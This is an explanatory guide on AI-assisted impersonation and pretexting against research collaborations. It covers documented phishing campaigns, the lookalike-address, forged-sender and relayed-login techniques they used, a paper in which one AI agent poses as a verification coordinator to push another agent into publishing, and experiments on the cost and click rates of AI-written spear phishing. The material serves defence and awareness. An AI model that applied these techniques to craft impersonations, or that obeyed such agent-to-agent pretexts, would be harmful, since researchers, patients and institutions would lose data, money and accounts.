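# Protecting research collaborations from AI-driven impersonation and pretexting

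## What impersonation and pretexting are, and why research is exposed

In security, impersonation means posing as a particular real person or organisation in order to be trusted. A pretext is an invented story that makes a false request look reasonable, and pretexting is the use of such a story. Most attacks on research groups that involve either impersonation or pretexting involve both, because someone posing as a partner at another university still needs a reason for writing. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists executives, colleagues and outside suppliers as the usual disguises. Companies face these attacks too, but research groups differ in that they publish the names of their collaborators and that a request for data from a stranger is often genuine.

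### The terms in one example

In an invented example, two universities share a study. Ines Duarte, a postdoctoral researcher at one, looks after the code and patient data, and Martin Keogh leads the other university's half.

On Monday everyone at Duarte's university receives an email about a full mailbox, with a link to a fake login page. The email isn't aimed at Duarte in particular. It is phishing, a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click, log in, send something or reply.

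On Tuesday she receives a message sent only to her. The sender mentions the poster she presented last week and offers a link to photographs of the session. This is spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person using details about them. The sender does not claim to be anyone she knows.

On Wednesday, someone using Martin Keogh's name writes to a researcher and asks her to send a file of raw data. The sender claims to be at a site visit with the funder and unable to get into the shared drive, and says the panel wants to see the data by five o'clock. Using Keogh's name is impersonation, and the story about the site visit, the locked drive and the deadline is the pretext.

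On Thursday the false Keogh writes to the finance office at Duarte's university. He says his own university has changed banks and the next instalment of the grant should go to a new account. This is business email compromise, a fraud in which someone uses a false or hijacked email identity to ask an organisation for money or information.

Official definitions differ slightly, and a group that uses the narrow ones will miss some attacks. Several of the definitions in NIST's *phishing*, the US standards institute's glossary entry, require a fake website. Wednesday's message has no website or link; the attacker wants the attachment to Duarte's reply. *PiMRef* (2025), a paper on detecting spear phishing, suits research better because it counts a reply or a phone call among the things a phisher may want. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint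 Center, ties that fraud mainly to the takeover of genuine accounts for unauthorised transfers, but adds that the criminals often ask employees for personal information. A request for a list of staff records is therefore the same type of fraud as a false invoice.

Pretexting also takes longer than bulk phishing. Muncaster (2025), in *How to protect your organization from a pretexting attack*, a guide for the telecoms company Verizon, describes attackers who research the victim for longer, exchange more messages and expect to gain more. The false Keogh might have exchanged friendly messages about the wording of an abstract for three weeks before he mentioned the data.

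### Three ways to appear to be a colleague

The recipient of an email identifies its sender from one line, the From field, which contains a name and an address. The sender can choose any name. The part of the address after the @ sign, called the domain, normally identifies the sender's organisation. For example, if Keogh's real address is m.keogh@northlab.example, the domain is northlab.example. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways to falsify the From field.

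| Way | What Duarte sees | Where her reply goes |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike address | "Martin Keogh" and, if her mail program shows it, an address such as m.keogh@north-lab.example | To the attacker |
| Forged sender address | "Martin Keogh", m.keogh@northlab.example, correct in every character | To Keogh, unless the attacker has set a different reply address |
| Account takeover | "Martin Keogh", m.keogh@northlab.example, perhaps in the middle of an existing conversation | To Keogh's own mailbox, which the attacker is reading |

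A lookalike address belongs to the attacker but resembles a real person's address or carries that person's name. The crudest kind is a new account at any mail provider with Keogh's name on it. This works because some mail programs show only the name until the reader asks for the address. In a variant from Veit and colleagues, the name field contains Keogh's true address, so a reader who sees only the name sees a correct address. Some programs look for an address in the name field and then reveal the real one, but a near-identical character in place of the @ sign can get past that check. Other attackers register a domain that differs from the real one by a hyphen or a zero in place of an o. Stobart (2022), in *Email Protection Basics in Microsoft 365*, gives the example of a Cyrillic letter а in an otherwise Latin address, which no reader could spot by eye.

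Mail servers automatically check whether a message came from the domain in its address. Messages from lookalike domains pass because the attacker owns the domain. Lookalikes also take little effort, since the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. *PiMRef* classifies about 90% of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, as imitating a sender without forging the address. That share may differ for attacks on researchers, because PhishPot is not a sample of those.

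A forged sender address is the real person's address, put in the From field by someone with no right to use it. Email allows this because the sender's software fills in that field. Each message also carries a separate return address for mail servers, which need not match the From address. Stobart notes that Outlook displays only the From address. A domain's owner can publish a policy, known as DMARC, that specifies what receiving servers should do with mail that fails its checks. If the policy is set to take no action, the forged message still reaches the inbox, according to MITRE ATT&CK. Duarte's protection therefore depends partly on how Keogh's university has configured its domain, which Duarte cannot change and would not normally think to look up. North Korean operators have exploited weak DMARC policies while posing as academics and journalists, according to a US government advisory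 on IC3's site.

In an account takeover, someone else uses a person's genuine account. The address is right, the automatic checks pass because the email comes from the real account, and the intruder can read years of correspondence. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which recipients wrote back to ask whether an email was authentic. The attacker answered them from the hijacked account and deleted the traces from the owner's mailbox. Ho and colleagues collected 1,902 phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations in 2018. Over 80% of the attacks fell within the account owner's normal working hours, so odd timing would have given few of them away.

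Most of those intruders made little use of what they had. Only 13 of 180 incidents contained content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed recipients by name. Ho and colleagues suggest that the attackers did not think writing hundreds of individual messages was worth the effort. That explanation fits the numbers, but tailoring messages now takes far less effort than it did in 2018.

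Notifications from file-sharing services fall between these types. An attacker can open an account in Keogh's name, share a document with Duarte, and add a message to the invitation. The service then sends the email from its own address, and only the name inside it is false.

### Person, truth and entitlement

Every request raises the questions of whether the sender is who they claim to be, whether what they say is true, and whether they are entitled to what they ask for. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates these questions for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act by themselves. In the paper's opening scenario, an organisation has asked its agent to draft an event brief. Another agent, which had agreed to help, announces that it is the verification coordinator, declares the brief checked and asks for immediate publication.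 The second agent may be who it claims to be, but the brief could still be inaccurate, and the organisation had approved only a draft. The same argument applies when the parties are people.

Suppose Duarte rings Keogh on the number she has had for two years, and he really does want the file. His identity is not in doubt, but he may still be wrong on the facts. The impersonator may have written to him that the ethics committee has approved the transfer, and he repeats this to Keogh.

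Or suppose the facts are right as well. The site visit is happening and the panel has asked for the data, but the hospital that supplied the records allowed access only to four named analysts, and Keogh is not one of them. Duarte is then not allowed to send the data, even though Keogh is a genuine colleague and the story is true.

The reverse case is the most dangerous for researchers, because they are trained to check claims. The attacker found the date of the site visit on the funder's website. Duarte looks up the date, finds it correct, and confirms the panel's membership too. She then sends the data to a stranger, because she never verified the sender. Keogh himself might be on the hospital's list, but that doesn't help, since an impersonator would choose his name for that reason.

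Earlier agreements make it especially hard to tell what someone is entitled to. If Duarte sent Keogh a summary table in March, a request that includes "as we agreed in the spring" can make the raw records sound like part of the same favour. Boots treats this kind of appeal as a separate route of influence, and connects the wider problem with what computer scientists call the confused deputy, in which a party with real authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the attacker needs Duarte's access to open the patient data.

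In the design Boots describes, identity, evidence and permission are checked against records that the requester has no control over. For Duarte, those records would be a phone number she already had, the committee's own approval letter and the hospital's agreement. A copy of the letter attached to the request would not count, because it comes from the person whose honesty is in doubt.

### What a collaboration holds that is worth taking

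In its 2019 assessment *The cyber threat to Universities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected attacks to come mainly from criminals seeking money and states seeking personal data and intellectual property. It judged that crime would cause more visible disruption, but that espionage would cause greater lasting damage. An ordinary research collaboration has plenty of what both kinds of attacker want.

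Unpublished results are valuable because a rival who has them can publish first or file a patent. Code can be worth copying, but permission to change it is often more useful to an attacker, since altering a shared program affects everyone who runs it. MITRE D3FEND's *Impersonation* entry lists model repositories and software registries, from which people download AI models and programs, among the likely targets. Restricted data includes patient records and anything a group holds under licence, and its loss harms people who never dealt with the attacker. In laboratory sciences, a supplier or colleague may also ship cell lines, strains or controlled reagents based on a known name and a delivery address.

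Grant money moves between institutions in instalments, and each payment gives someone posing as a partner an opportunity to send new bank details. Attackers also want researchers' accounts, both to reach resources such as the journal library and the computing cluster and to impersonate the account holders. MITRE ATT&CK notes that a compromised account at one organisation can support impersonation against others, so the least secure partner in a consortium puts the rest at risk. An impostor can also pose as an editor to request a confidential manuscript, or as a reviewer to recommend that a journal accept a paper.

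### How outsiders map a collaboration

NCSC observed that a university's website is enough to identify whom to target, how to reach them and what story to tell. Papers add the members of a collaboration, their institutions and usually an email address for the corresponding author. The contributions statement records who handled the data, the funding statement names the grant, and the data availability statement often names the person to ask for access. Staff pages list job titles and phone numbers, and code repositories show who may approve changes. A conference programme shows when someone will be presenting in another time zone and therefore slow to answer the phone.

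Everything in Wednesday's message to Duarte could have come from such pages. The contributions statement of the study's first paper gave her name and role, the funder's calendar showed Keogh's absence, and the paper's last paragraph mentioned the shared data. Publishing these details wasn't careless, because funders and journals require most of them. A group that took down its staff page would still have its papers in libraries.

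Research is also exposed because signs that might alert a company are normal in collaborations. Collaborators work at different institutions, with no shared staff directory or IT desk. Many organisations put a banner on outside email, but Duarte sees it on every message from the real Keogh. Researchers change jobs often, and some write from personal accounts, so "please use my new address" arouses little suspicion. NCSC adds that rapid turnover of staff and students makes awareness hard to maintain.

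Survey figures are consistent with this exposure but do not measure it closely. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), found that 79% of colleges and universities that had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months reported people impersonating the institution or its staff, compared with 28% of businesses that had noticed one. The share for colleges and universities was 68% a year earlier, but the sample included only 33 colleges and 49 universities, so the rise is only indicative. The question also covers impostors who approached students or suppliers, so the figure does not show how often somebody posed as a colleague to a researcher.

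### What AI can do for an impersonator

Each step of such an attack used to need a patient person, but software can now do most of the work. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can search a collaboration's public pages and compile a profile of each member's current projects, co-authors, travel and turns of phrase. It can write an opening message in the language of the field, without the clumsy English that once gave many attackers away, and vary it for every member of a consortium. It can then correspond for weeks, answering technical questions and keeping track of what it has told each recipient. Voice-cloning software can imitate the impersonated colleague's voice from a short recording of a lecture or podcast. IEEE's *Impersonation Attacks* describes criminals who have already used copied voices and video to pose as executives in live calls, and Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive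 Summary* (2026) reports that attackers in general are using the telephone more. A call from an unfamiliar number in Keogh's voice is therefore weak evidence that Keogh is speaking.

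## How colleagues have been impersonated in research

The best-documented impersonations of researchers' colleagues took place in writing, mostly by email and once in a workplace chat. The victims and investigators mention no cloned voices or fabricated video. By contrast, in a Hong Kong fraud, a finance employee paid out company money after a video call with fake executives. The people who impersonated researchers' colleagues differed mainly in what they wanted. One allegedly asked colleagues for restricted software and received it by email. Two espionage groups wanted passwords, and the people who write to scientists at one US laboratory posing as admirers ultimately seem to want money.

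### Asking for the software

In September 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against Song Wu, a Chinese engineer, over emails he allegedly sent between January 2017 and December 2021. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia (*Chinese National Charged for Multi-Year “Spear-Phishing” Campaign*), Song worked for Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned maker of civilian and military aircraft. Prosecutors allege that he opened email accounts in the names of US-based researchers and engineers and used them to ask others in the field for software. He faces 14 counts of wire fraud, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison, and 14 counts of aggravated identity theft, which add a mandatory two years on conviction.

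In *NASA Investigators Expose a Chinese National Phishing for Defense Software*, NASA's Office of Inspector General gives its own account of the case and writes as though Song's guilt were settled. But he remains at large, so no court has tried the case, and the law presumes him innocent.

Investigators say Song and unidentified accomplices studied their targets at length and then posed as the targets' real friends and colleagues. One of the false identities was an established aerospace professor who often worked with NASA. The impostor opened a Gmail account in the professor's name, a crude kind of lookalike address. The emails went to dozens of people at NASA, the US armed forces, the Federal Aviation Administration, private companies and universities in six states.

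The emails all made much the same request, for a copy of a program or its source code. *Multi-year spear-phishing campaign finally caught* (Love, 2024) names CBAero, which predicts the aerodynamics of aerospace vehicles, and DAC, a simulation code that only the US government may use. An email reproduced in Beyond Identity's *Chinese national accused by feds of spear phishing* asks for a third program, NASCART-GT. Source code was more valuable because anyone who has it can modify a program as well as run it. Prosecutors say that software of this kind could help an engineer develop tactical missiles.

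Some recipients sent what the false colleague wanted and, according to NASA OIG, unwittingly broke export control laws, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. A researcher who falls for such a request may therefore face legal trouble. The scheme that prosecutors describe needed no malware or stolen password, and a stronger login would not have stopped it, because a person with legitimate access did the copying. Even a phone call to the real professor would not have settled everything, because a university professor may have no right to a program reserved for the government.

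The scheme came to light when somebody reported the fake Gmail account in the professor's name to NASA's cybercrime investigators, who found that it was one of many. Looking back, they list two clues in Song's emails: he asked for the same software several times, and he did not explain why he needed it. They also list general signs of export fraud, such as unusual payment methods, sudden changes in the terms or source of payment, and odd shipping arrangements, but a researcher who emails code to a friend for free would never see these. Repeated requests are also hard to spot if they go to different people, because each recipient sees only one. A missing explanation is a useful sign of a careless impostor, but anyone with a language model can now produce a plausible technical reason in seconds.

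### Asking for an opinion, then for a login

An impersonator who wants access to someone's account has to get that person to a login page. Two espionage groups did this by first starting an ordinary professional exchange with their targets.

The Record's *Russian spies impersonating Western researchers in ongoing hacking campaign*, from about January 2024, describes the earlier campaign. The hackers emailed several academics, including Keir Giles, a British author on Russia and a consulting fellow at the think tank Chatham House. Two security companies, Secureworks and Mandiant, analysed the emails to Giles, and both attributed them to a group known as Star Blizzard or Coldriver, which the British government links to the FSB, Russia's security service. Secureworks' director of threat research was only moderately confident in the attribution, partly because the attackers had used a Russian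 hosting company, which he found a little odd for this group.

The attackers opened a Proton Mail account in the name of a researcher whom Giles knew. The address had the same format as the researcher's real Gmail address, and the account used the same profile picture. To impersonate a second colleague, they replaced a lowercase L with a capital i. They also seem to have written, or at least obtained, real articles to send, because one victim returned comments on a draft to an address they controlled.

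The impersonators asked their targets to look at a draft, a request academics receive every week. One supposed draft was an opinion piece about sanctions on Moscow, and another was a version of Ukraine's maritime security strategy. The attached PDF showed blurred text under a button marked "Open in Google Drive", which led to a fake Google login page that captured the victim's password and one-time code. Several pages at the end looked blank but contained white text, apparently rearranged passages from *The Little Prince*, perhaps to get the file past spam filters.

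The correspondence suggests that the attackers got into several researchers' accounts. Earlier cases show more clearly what they do with such access. After Russian hackers broke into the email of Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, private letters between him and his associates appeared online as part of a disinformation story. The Institute for Statecraft, a think tank, closed after its internal emails were published. The leaks also exposed people who had only written to the account holder.

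Giles escaped partly by luck. He got to the first email late in the day, when he was in no hurry, and noticed that the address was unusual and that this colleague would not normally send a password-protected PDF. A newer member of a collaboration might not know a colleague's habits well enough to notice the second sign. Another target, whose account the attackers had probably entered, stopped speaking to colleagues after learning that the article was a lure, possibly out of humiliation, according to The Record. A victim who goes quiet can't warn the attackers' next target, and NCSC responded to the case by urging victims not to feel ashamed.

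In July 2026 a different group used much the same opening on experts in AI policy. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the email security company Proofpoint, calls the group TA419 and describes it as aligned with China. The attribution rests on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. According to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026), this was the first public report on the group, although TA419 had been trying to steal logins from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Otto (2026) notes in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that Proofpoint does not directly tie the activity to the Chinese government, which denies conducting cyber espionage.

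TA419 impersonated people its targets would be pleased to hear from. In a February attempt, it posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and wrote to an analyst at a US think tank. Markovic (2026), in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, gives the subject line as "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The military's use of Claude was publicly controversial at the time, so an analyst might well have expected someone at the company to ask. From 8 July, TA419 wrote as Lynne Parker, formerly a senior official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

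The July attack went as follows.

1. The first email contained an invitation and no malicious link. It asked the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee", or to contribute to a report by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations on AI export controls and supply chains.
2. If the recipient replied, the group sent a shortened link, supposedly to further information.
3. The link opened a page with a OneDrive loading screen. Behind the screen, the page ran a check of the kind that websites use to keep out automated visitors.
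4. A second page displayed what looked like a shared OneDrive folder. When the visitor clicked on a document, a Chrome window seemed to open and ask for a Microsoft login. The attackers had drawn this window inside the web page.
5. The page passed whatever the visitor typed to Microsoft, which completed a genuine login, one-time code included. The attackers had designed the page to keep the session that resulted, and it accepted the "Keep me signed in" prompt by itself.

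A relayed sign-in page is a fake page that passes the victim's details to the real service and keeps the session. The victim sees it only after answering a polite email. By then, they have chosen to join the conversation and are expecting a link.

*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, describes how one target recognised the impersonation. Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a University of Pennsylvania centre on media and technology, received an email from the false Parker inviting him to join "a new AI policy project". It felt "slightly, nebulously off" to him, and he asked other people in the field, who helped him see that the sender was an impostor. Parker told Reuters that she knew of two people who had received such messages in early July.

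A search for the advisory committee named in the invitation, which was fictitious, might have raised doubts, but a search for the Senate committee would not have, because that committee is real.

In July, TA419 targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. Proofpoint took the choice of targets as a sign that the group was interested in US policymaking more than in technology alone. Otto notes that the company named no victims and did not say whether the group got into any account. Other hackers have used similar tactics. Mascellino reports that, according to a committee of the US House of Representatives, hackers linked to the Chinese state posed as the congressman John Moolenaar in 2025.

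### Strangers who admire the work

Attackers can also invent an identity. In 2026 Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, warned its staff about emails from polite strangers who praise their research. Most of these senders appear to be invented, so the emails are pretexting but not strictly impersonation. They still work because scientists also get genuine emails from strangers.

The senders prepare by reading the target's public work. In one sample message, the sender asks an accelerator scientist whether small changes in the design of superconducting magnets affect how consistently particle beams perform. In others, the sender poses as a private collection curator, an adviser on international schooling for royal families or a consultant on "long-term family development planning". The subject lines look academic ("Question About Your Work in Geophysics and Earth Systems"),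 although one reads "hope we can catch up during my visit next month", as if the sender and target had already met.

The correspondent spends weeks or months gaining the scientist's trust, and only then tries to get them to download something, log in to a fake page, invest money or make a payment. This is a form of "pig butchering", a fraud named after the fattening of a pig before slaughter. Dozens of staff had engaged with the senders by the time of the warning. Berkeley Lab gives no figure for money or accounts lost, so it is unclear how many of these conversations reached the last stage.

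Berkeley Lab's list of warning signs includes personal details that a professional would leave out, and pressure to move the conversation to private email, WhatsApp or Telegram, where the laboratory's security team can't see it. In the sample message about magnets, the sender asks a technical question, then abruptly adds that, thanks to the scientist's article, "I did not back down like I used to", and that a friend was unhappy about it. Berkeley Lab expects attackers to change such habits, however, and another sign on its list, specific questions about the recipient's research, also fits a good doctoral applicant. The laboratory does not want to disrupt genuine correspondence, but a scientist who strictly followed its advice not to reply to unexpected praise from strangers would ignore some real students.

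The criminologist Suleman Lazarus calls this kind of approach "scholar-baiting", a branch of spear phishing that works through narrative. *What is scholar-baiting?* (Lazarus, 2025) uses autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience, to describe scammers who wrote to him in academic language, cited his publications and told emotionally charged stories. It also describes "document staging", the use of realistic documents to make the story plausible and reduce suspicion. The Russian group's draft articles fit that description well.

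Lazarus argues that scholars who study harm and injustice are at particular risk because their professional ethics call for responding to people in distress. His evidence is one person's experience, so it can't establish that such scholars receive more of these messages or fall for more of them. His account does show a weakness that fact-checking would miss. A request for help gives the reader a moral reason to keep replying, and a scholar may feel that asking for proof would be unkind.

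Some flatterers use the names of real people and organisations. In NordMedia Network's *When the Scam Knows Your Work*, an academic describes messages received during the summer of 2026. One came from a supposed acquisitions editor, at a time when the publisher Penguin Random House had issued an alert about people posing as its employees. Another invited the academic to an interview on a books programme of Australia's national broadcaster. A third appeared to be from a real novelist who wanted to talk about the writing process. The broadcaster's supposed invitation came from a Gmail address containing "nationall", and the initials in the supposed novelist's address did not match those in her signature. The academic lost nothing, but now worries about deleting a genuine request because it resembles the false ones.

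### A familiar name in a chat workspace

Many groups that write software together talk on Slack, a workplace chat service, and tend to treat it as more private than email. In April 2026, Robinson warned in *Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack* (2026) that somebody on Slack was impersonating a well-known community leader at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Robinson is chief security architect at OpenSSF, the foundation's security arm. The attacker had approached developers in Slack communities including the TODO Group, a network for people who run open-source programmes.

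The attack seems to have taken little preparation. It used a name the developers trusted and a page on Google Sites, where anyone can publish under Google's own domain. The page imitated the steps for joining a Google Workspace, asked for an email address and a verification code, and then told visitors to install a "Google certificate". Such certificates tell a computer which encrypted connections to trust, and the false one allowed the attacker to intercept the victim's encrypted traffic. On a Mac, a script also downloaded and ran a program that could have given the attacker control of the machine.

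Robinson does not name any victims and credits the discovery only to reports from the community. Robinson advises anyone who followed the instructions to disconnect from the network, then replace every credential, including those for cloud services and for GitHub, where programmers store and share code. This advice indicates that the attack put those credentials at risk. Researchers who contribute to shared packages hold the same kind of access. Robinson also tells developers not to trust a name or profile in Slack, and to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel they already know.

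### The cases side by side

These cases are known because somebody noticed them, which limits what a research group can learn from them. Song allegedly kept going for almost five years, and an impostor who obtained a dataset with one well-judged email and never wrote again would probably appear in no indictment or security report. The cases also lean towards defence, foreign policy and security, where government investigators and specialist companies are looking. They do not include people who invent reviewer profiles to influence journals, and we cannot tell from them how often biologists or economists receive false requests for data.

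The clues have a similar bias because they come from attacks that failed or that someone later analyzed. All the email impersonators whose addresses are public wrote from their own accounts, and a wrong address exposed several of them. An attacker who took over a colleague's real account would not have left that clue, so the attack would have been less likely to appear on a list like this.

These cases are weak evidence about the use of AI in impersonation. Song's alleged emails ended in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the Russian campaign took place when language models were much less capable than they are now. TA419's invitations were about AI, but nobody has published evidence that it used AI to write them. Berkeley Lab states that scammers use AI to write to its staff, but does not explain how it knows. Good prose is also weak evidence of AI use, because the first false email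 to Giles was already in perfect English.

| Case | Identity borrowed | Channel | Request | Loss | Clue | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song Wu, 2017–2021 (allegations) | Real US researchers and engineers, including an aerospace professor | Email from lookalike accounts | A copy of restricted software or its source code | Some recipients sent software | Repeated requests without a reason; a report of the false account | None documented; predates ChatGPT |
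| Russian campaign, about 2023–2024 | Fellow researchers | Email from lookalike accounts | Comments on a draft, then a Google login | Apparently several email accounts | Unusual address; a type of attachment the colleague would not send | None documented |
| TA419, February and July 2026 | A former White House official, an economist, an Anthropic employee | Email, then a link | Advice or committee work, then a Microsoft login | Unknown | A vague sense that something was off, then questions to others in the field | None documented |
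| Berkeley Lab's admirers, 2026 | Mostly invented people | Email, then private messaging | Conversation, then a download, login or payment | Dozens of staff engaged; further losses unknown | A turn to personal matters; a push to leave work email | Stated by the laboratory, without published evidence |
| Messages to a Nordic academic, summer 2026 | A broadcaster, a novelist, a publisher's editor | Email | A reply, an interview or a book feature | None | Misspelled address; initials that did not match | Suspected from the detail and polish |
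| Linux Foundation leader, April 2026 | A well-known community leader | Slack | A verification code and the installation of a certificate | Unknown | Unknown; community members reported it | None documented |

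## What AI adds to an impersonation

Almost none of the cases above includes evidence that the impostor used AI, so a research group can't use them to judge how much difference AI makes. It can learn this from experiments, because the people who run them know who or what wrote each message. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers tested AI at tailoring emails to their recipients, matching the prose of human writers, keeping up a friendly conversation for a week and copying a voice. They measured clicks, replies, ratings and small favours, and no participant lost any research.

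### Tailored emails at one university

The largest of these experiments was part of regular anti-phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent a test email to each of 7,741 employees. They first searched the web for the employees' addresses and found public information on 4,010 people. For most of these people, an AI model wrote an individual email from this information. For 100 of them, chosen at random, a senior phishing researcher wrote the email by hand from the same information. Everyone else received either a generic password-reset notice written by people or a generic survey invitation written by AI.

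The tailored emails came from invented people at outside organisations that an academic might hear from, such as a conference or a training programme. Most were conference invitations, seminar announcements or proposals to collaborate. None used the name of a colleague the recipient knew.

| Email | Writer | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
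| Tailored | Researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic | AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic | People | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% of emails sent for the AI's tailored emails, and 3.9% of emails delivered for the two generic emails combined. They conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate, and report a 2.74-fold increase, but that figure matches their data only if the researcher's emails are counted together with the AI's. The AI's emails alone had 2.6 times the click rate of the generic ones.

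Even 2.6 is probably too high an estimate of the effect of tailoring, because the tailored emails went only to people with public information, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. For a fairer comparison, the experiment also sent a generic email to 600 people with public information. Of the 547 emails that reached them, 32 drew a click, or 5.9%, compared with 3.6% among people without public information. Among people with public information, the AI's tailored emails drew clicks at about 1.8 times the rate of generic ones. That is still a clear gain, though some of it may come from the subject matter, since a conference invitation is more attractive than a password reset.

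People clicked least often when the AI had the most public information about them. The click rate was 6.3% among those with the fullest profiles, compared with 12.1% in the middle group and 12.7% among those with the thinnest. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that the model strayed from the concrete facts when it had more of them, which made the messages vaguer. A professor with a long web page may therefore have been less at risk than a doctoral student with one line on a staff list. However, this looks like a weakness of the model, and a better one could make more use of the professor's page.

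Several features of the experiment probably held the click rates down. The university had warned everyone a week earlier that test emails were coming, and it trains its staff regularly. The AI models were also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and a commercial model wrote better profiles in an informal trial. Two other features may have raised the click rates. The university's spam filter was set to let the test emails through, though this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. Somebody also read every email before it went out and removed four unsuitable ones, which a careless attacker would have sent.

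### What a click costs, and what it means

Czybik and colleagues put the budget for the 3,310 tailored emails at $150. At a click rate of 10.0%, the calculation is:

$150 ÷ (3,310 × 0.100) = $150 ÷ 331 ≈ $0.45 per click

Their more detailed accounts put the cost at about $120 for 4,010 emails, or $0.03 per email and $0.30 per click. Neither figure includes the time spent setting up the system or reading the emails before sending them.

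The researcher who wrote 100 emails by hand needed 11 hours and 40 minutes and got 24 clicks, about one for every 29 minutes of work. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each click cost nearly $15, more than 30 times as much as a click on the AI's emails. An attacker with $150 could get about ten clicks from the expert's emails or 330 from the AI's.

By these sums, AI is the better choice for an attacker who wants any way into an institution. Someone who wants the one dataset that Duarte holds would still do better with the expert, whose emails worked more than twice as often. The effort of tailoring emails seems to have put off Ho and colleagues' intruders in 2018, but tailoring now costs about three cents an email, so even an attacker who wants Duarte's data has no reason not to write to everyone on the project.

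Even if each person is unlikely to click, the chance that someone does grows with the size of the group. If each of ten members has a 10% chance of clicking, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 65%. At the generic rate of 3.9% it is 33%, and at the expert's 24.2% it is 94%.

At TU Braunschweig, the link led to a page of advice about phishing, and the researchers did not ask for a password. A real attacker would usually also need the visitor to log in or open a file, and some visitors would stop there, so click rates overstate the losses from an attack on logins. They also don't capture losses from an attack that asks for a reply. In the Song Wu case, victims could send software to the false professor without clicking on anything, so a test that counted clicks would have recorded no victims.

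### AI against human writers

The expert's lead at TU Braunschweig did not appear in a smaller trial. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) compares four kinds of email sent to 101 participants and reports click rates of 54% for human experts, 54% for AI working alone, and 56% for AI with human help. If the groups were equal, each had about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty points. It is better evidence that AI can write effective tailored emails than that AI equals an expert.

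Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison at a US public university, reported in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*. Working with the university's security team, they sent test emails to 9,129 employees, including academics, administrators and student workers. The emails simulated lateral phishing, in which the attacker writes from an account inside the victim's own organisation. They bypassed the filters and appeared to come from internal addresses. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote some of them, and a communications professional wrote the others from identical instructions.

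The experiment compared messages written by an AI and by a professional, using three stories: a supervisor asked a staff member to enter some details about professional development, an events address invited people to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and an unfamiliar employee offered a remote job. The AI's version did about as well as the professional's in the supervisor story and significantly better in the eclipse story. Overall, Bethany and colleagues judged the two writers equally effective.

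The study tested little besides the quality of the prose. The researchers chose the stories and gave both writers the same brief, then adjusted the professional's emails to match the AI's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. Neither writer had to work out what would interest a particular person, and only one professional took part. At TU Braunschweig, the writer had to pick a promising detail from a handful of web pages, and the human did better at this. Both results would make sense if AI had already caught up at writing a given message but was still worse at deciding what the message should be about.

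It is harder to say how long that lead will last. Czybik and colleagues treat the expert's 24.2% as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. However, it comes from 99 emails by one person, who spent seven minutes on each, and a patient human attacker could spend a day. A rate anywhere from about 17% to 34% would also fit the data. Every model in these experiments was out of date by late 2026.

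### A professor's name on the email

Most of these emails came from strangers or from a university office. *Testing Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Phishing Attacks based on Public Information* (Lin, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of California, Davis, tested something closer to the false Keogh. Six professors allowed Lin to impersonate them. Lin's software used publication records to identify 40 students, mostly in computer science and engineering, who worked with them, and Lin checked the relationships by hand. Each student then received, without warning, an email from a Gmail address resembling the professor's real one. The email, written by a GPT-3.5 program, recommended a paper in the student's field and gave a link, which recorded the click and then opened the paper.

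Lin asked for consent afterwards and counted only the 31 students who gave it. Thirty had opened the email, 15 (48%) had clicked the link, and 11 had replied to the fake professor to say they would read the paper. Eleven of the 15 clicks came within two hours.

The nine missing students matter in such a small sample. The click rate was 38% if none of them clicked and 60% if all of them did. A sample of 31 people connected to six professors is also far too limited to support Lin's further estimate that almost 970,000 of an assumed two million student researchers could fall for such emails.

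Lin also had no comparison group, such as emails written by a person or emails from a stranger recommending the same paper, so we can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the professor's name. The name probably explains much of the result. In Bethany and colleagues' experiment, the supervisor's email was among the most effective, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a student who gets a paper from a supervisor has good reason to open it. Opening a paper is also a much smaller step than sending a dataset.

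The replies may be more informative than the clicks, because a person who answers has accepted the sender as genuine and opened a conversation. TA419 waited for a reply before it sent a link. About a third of Lin's students replied after a single message.

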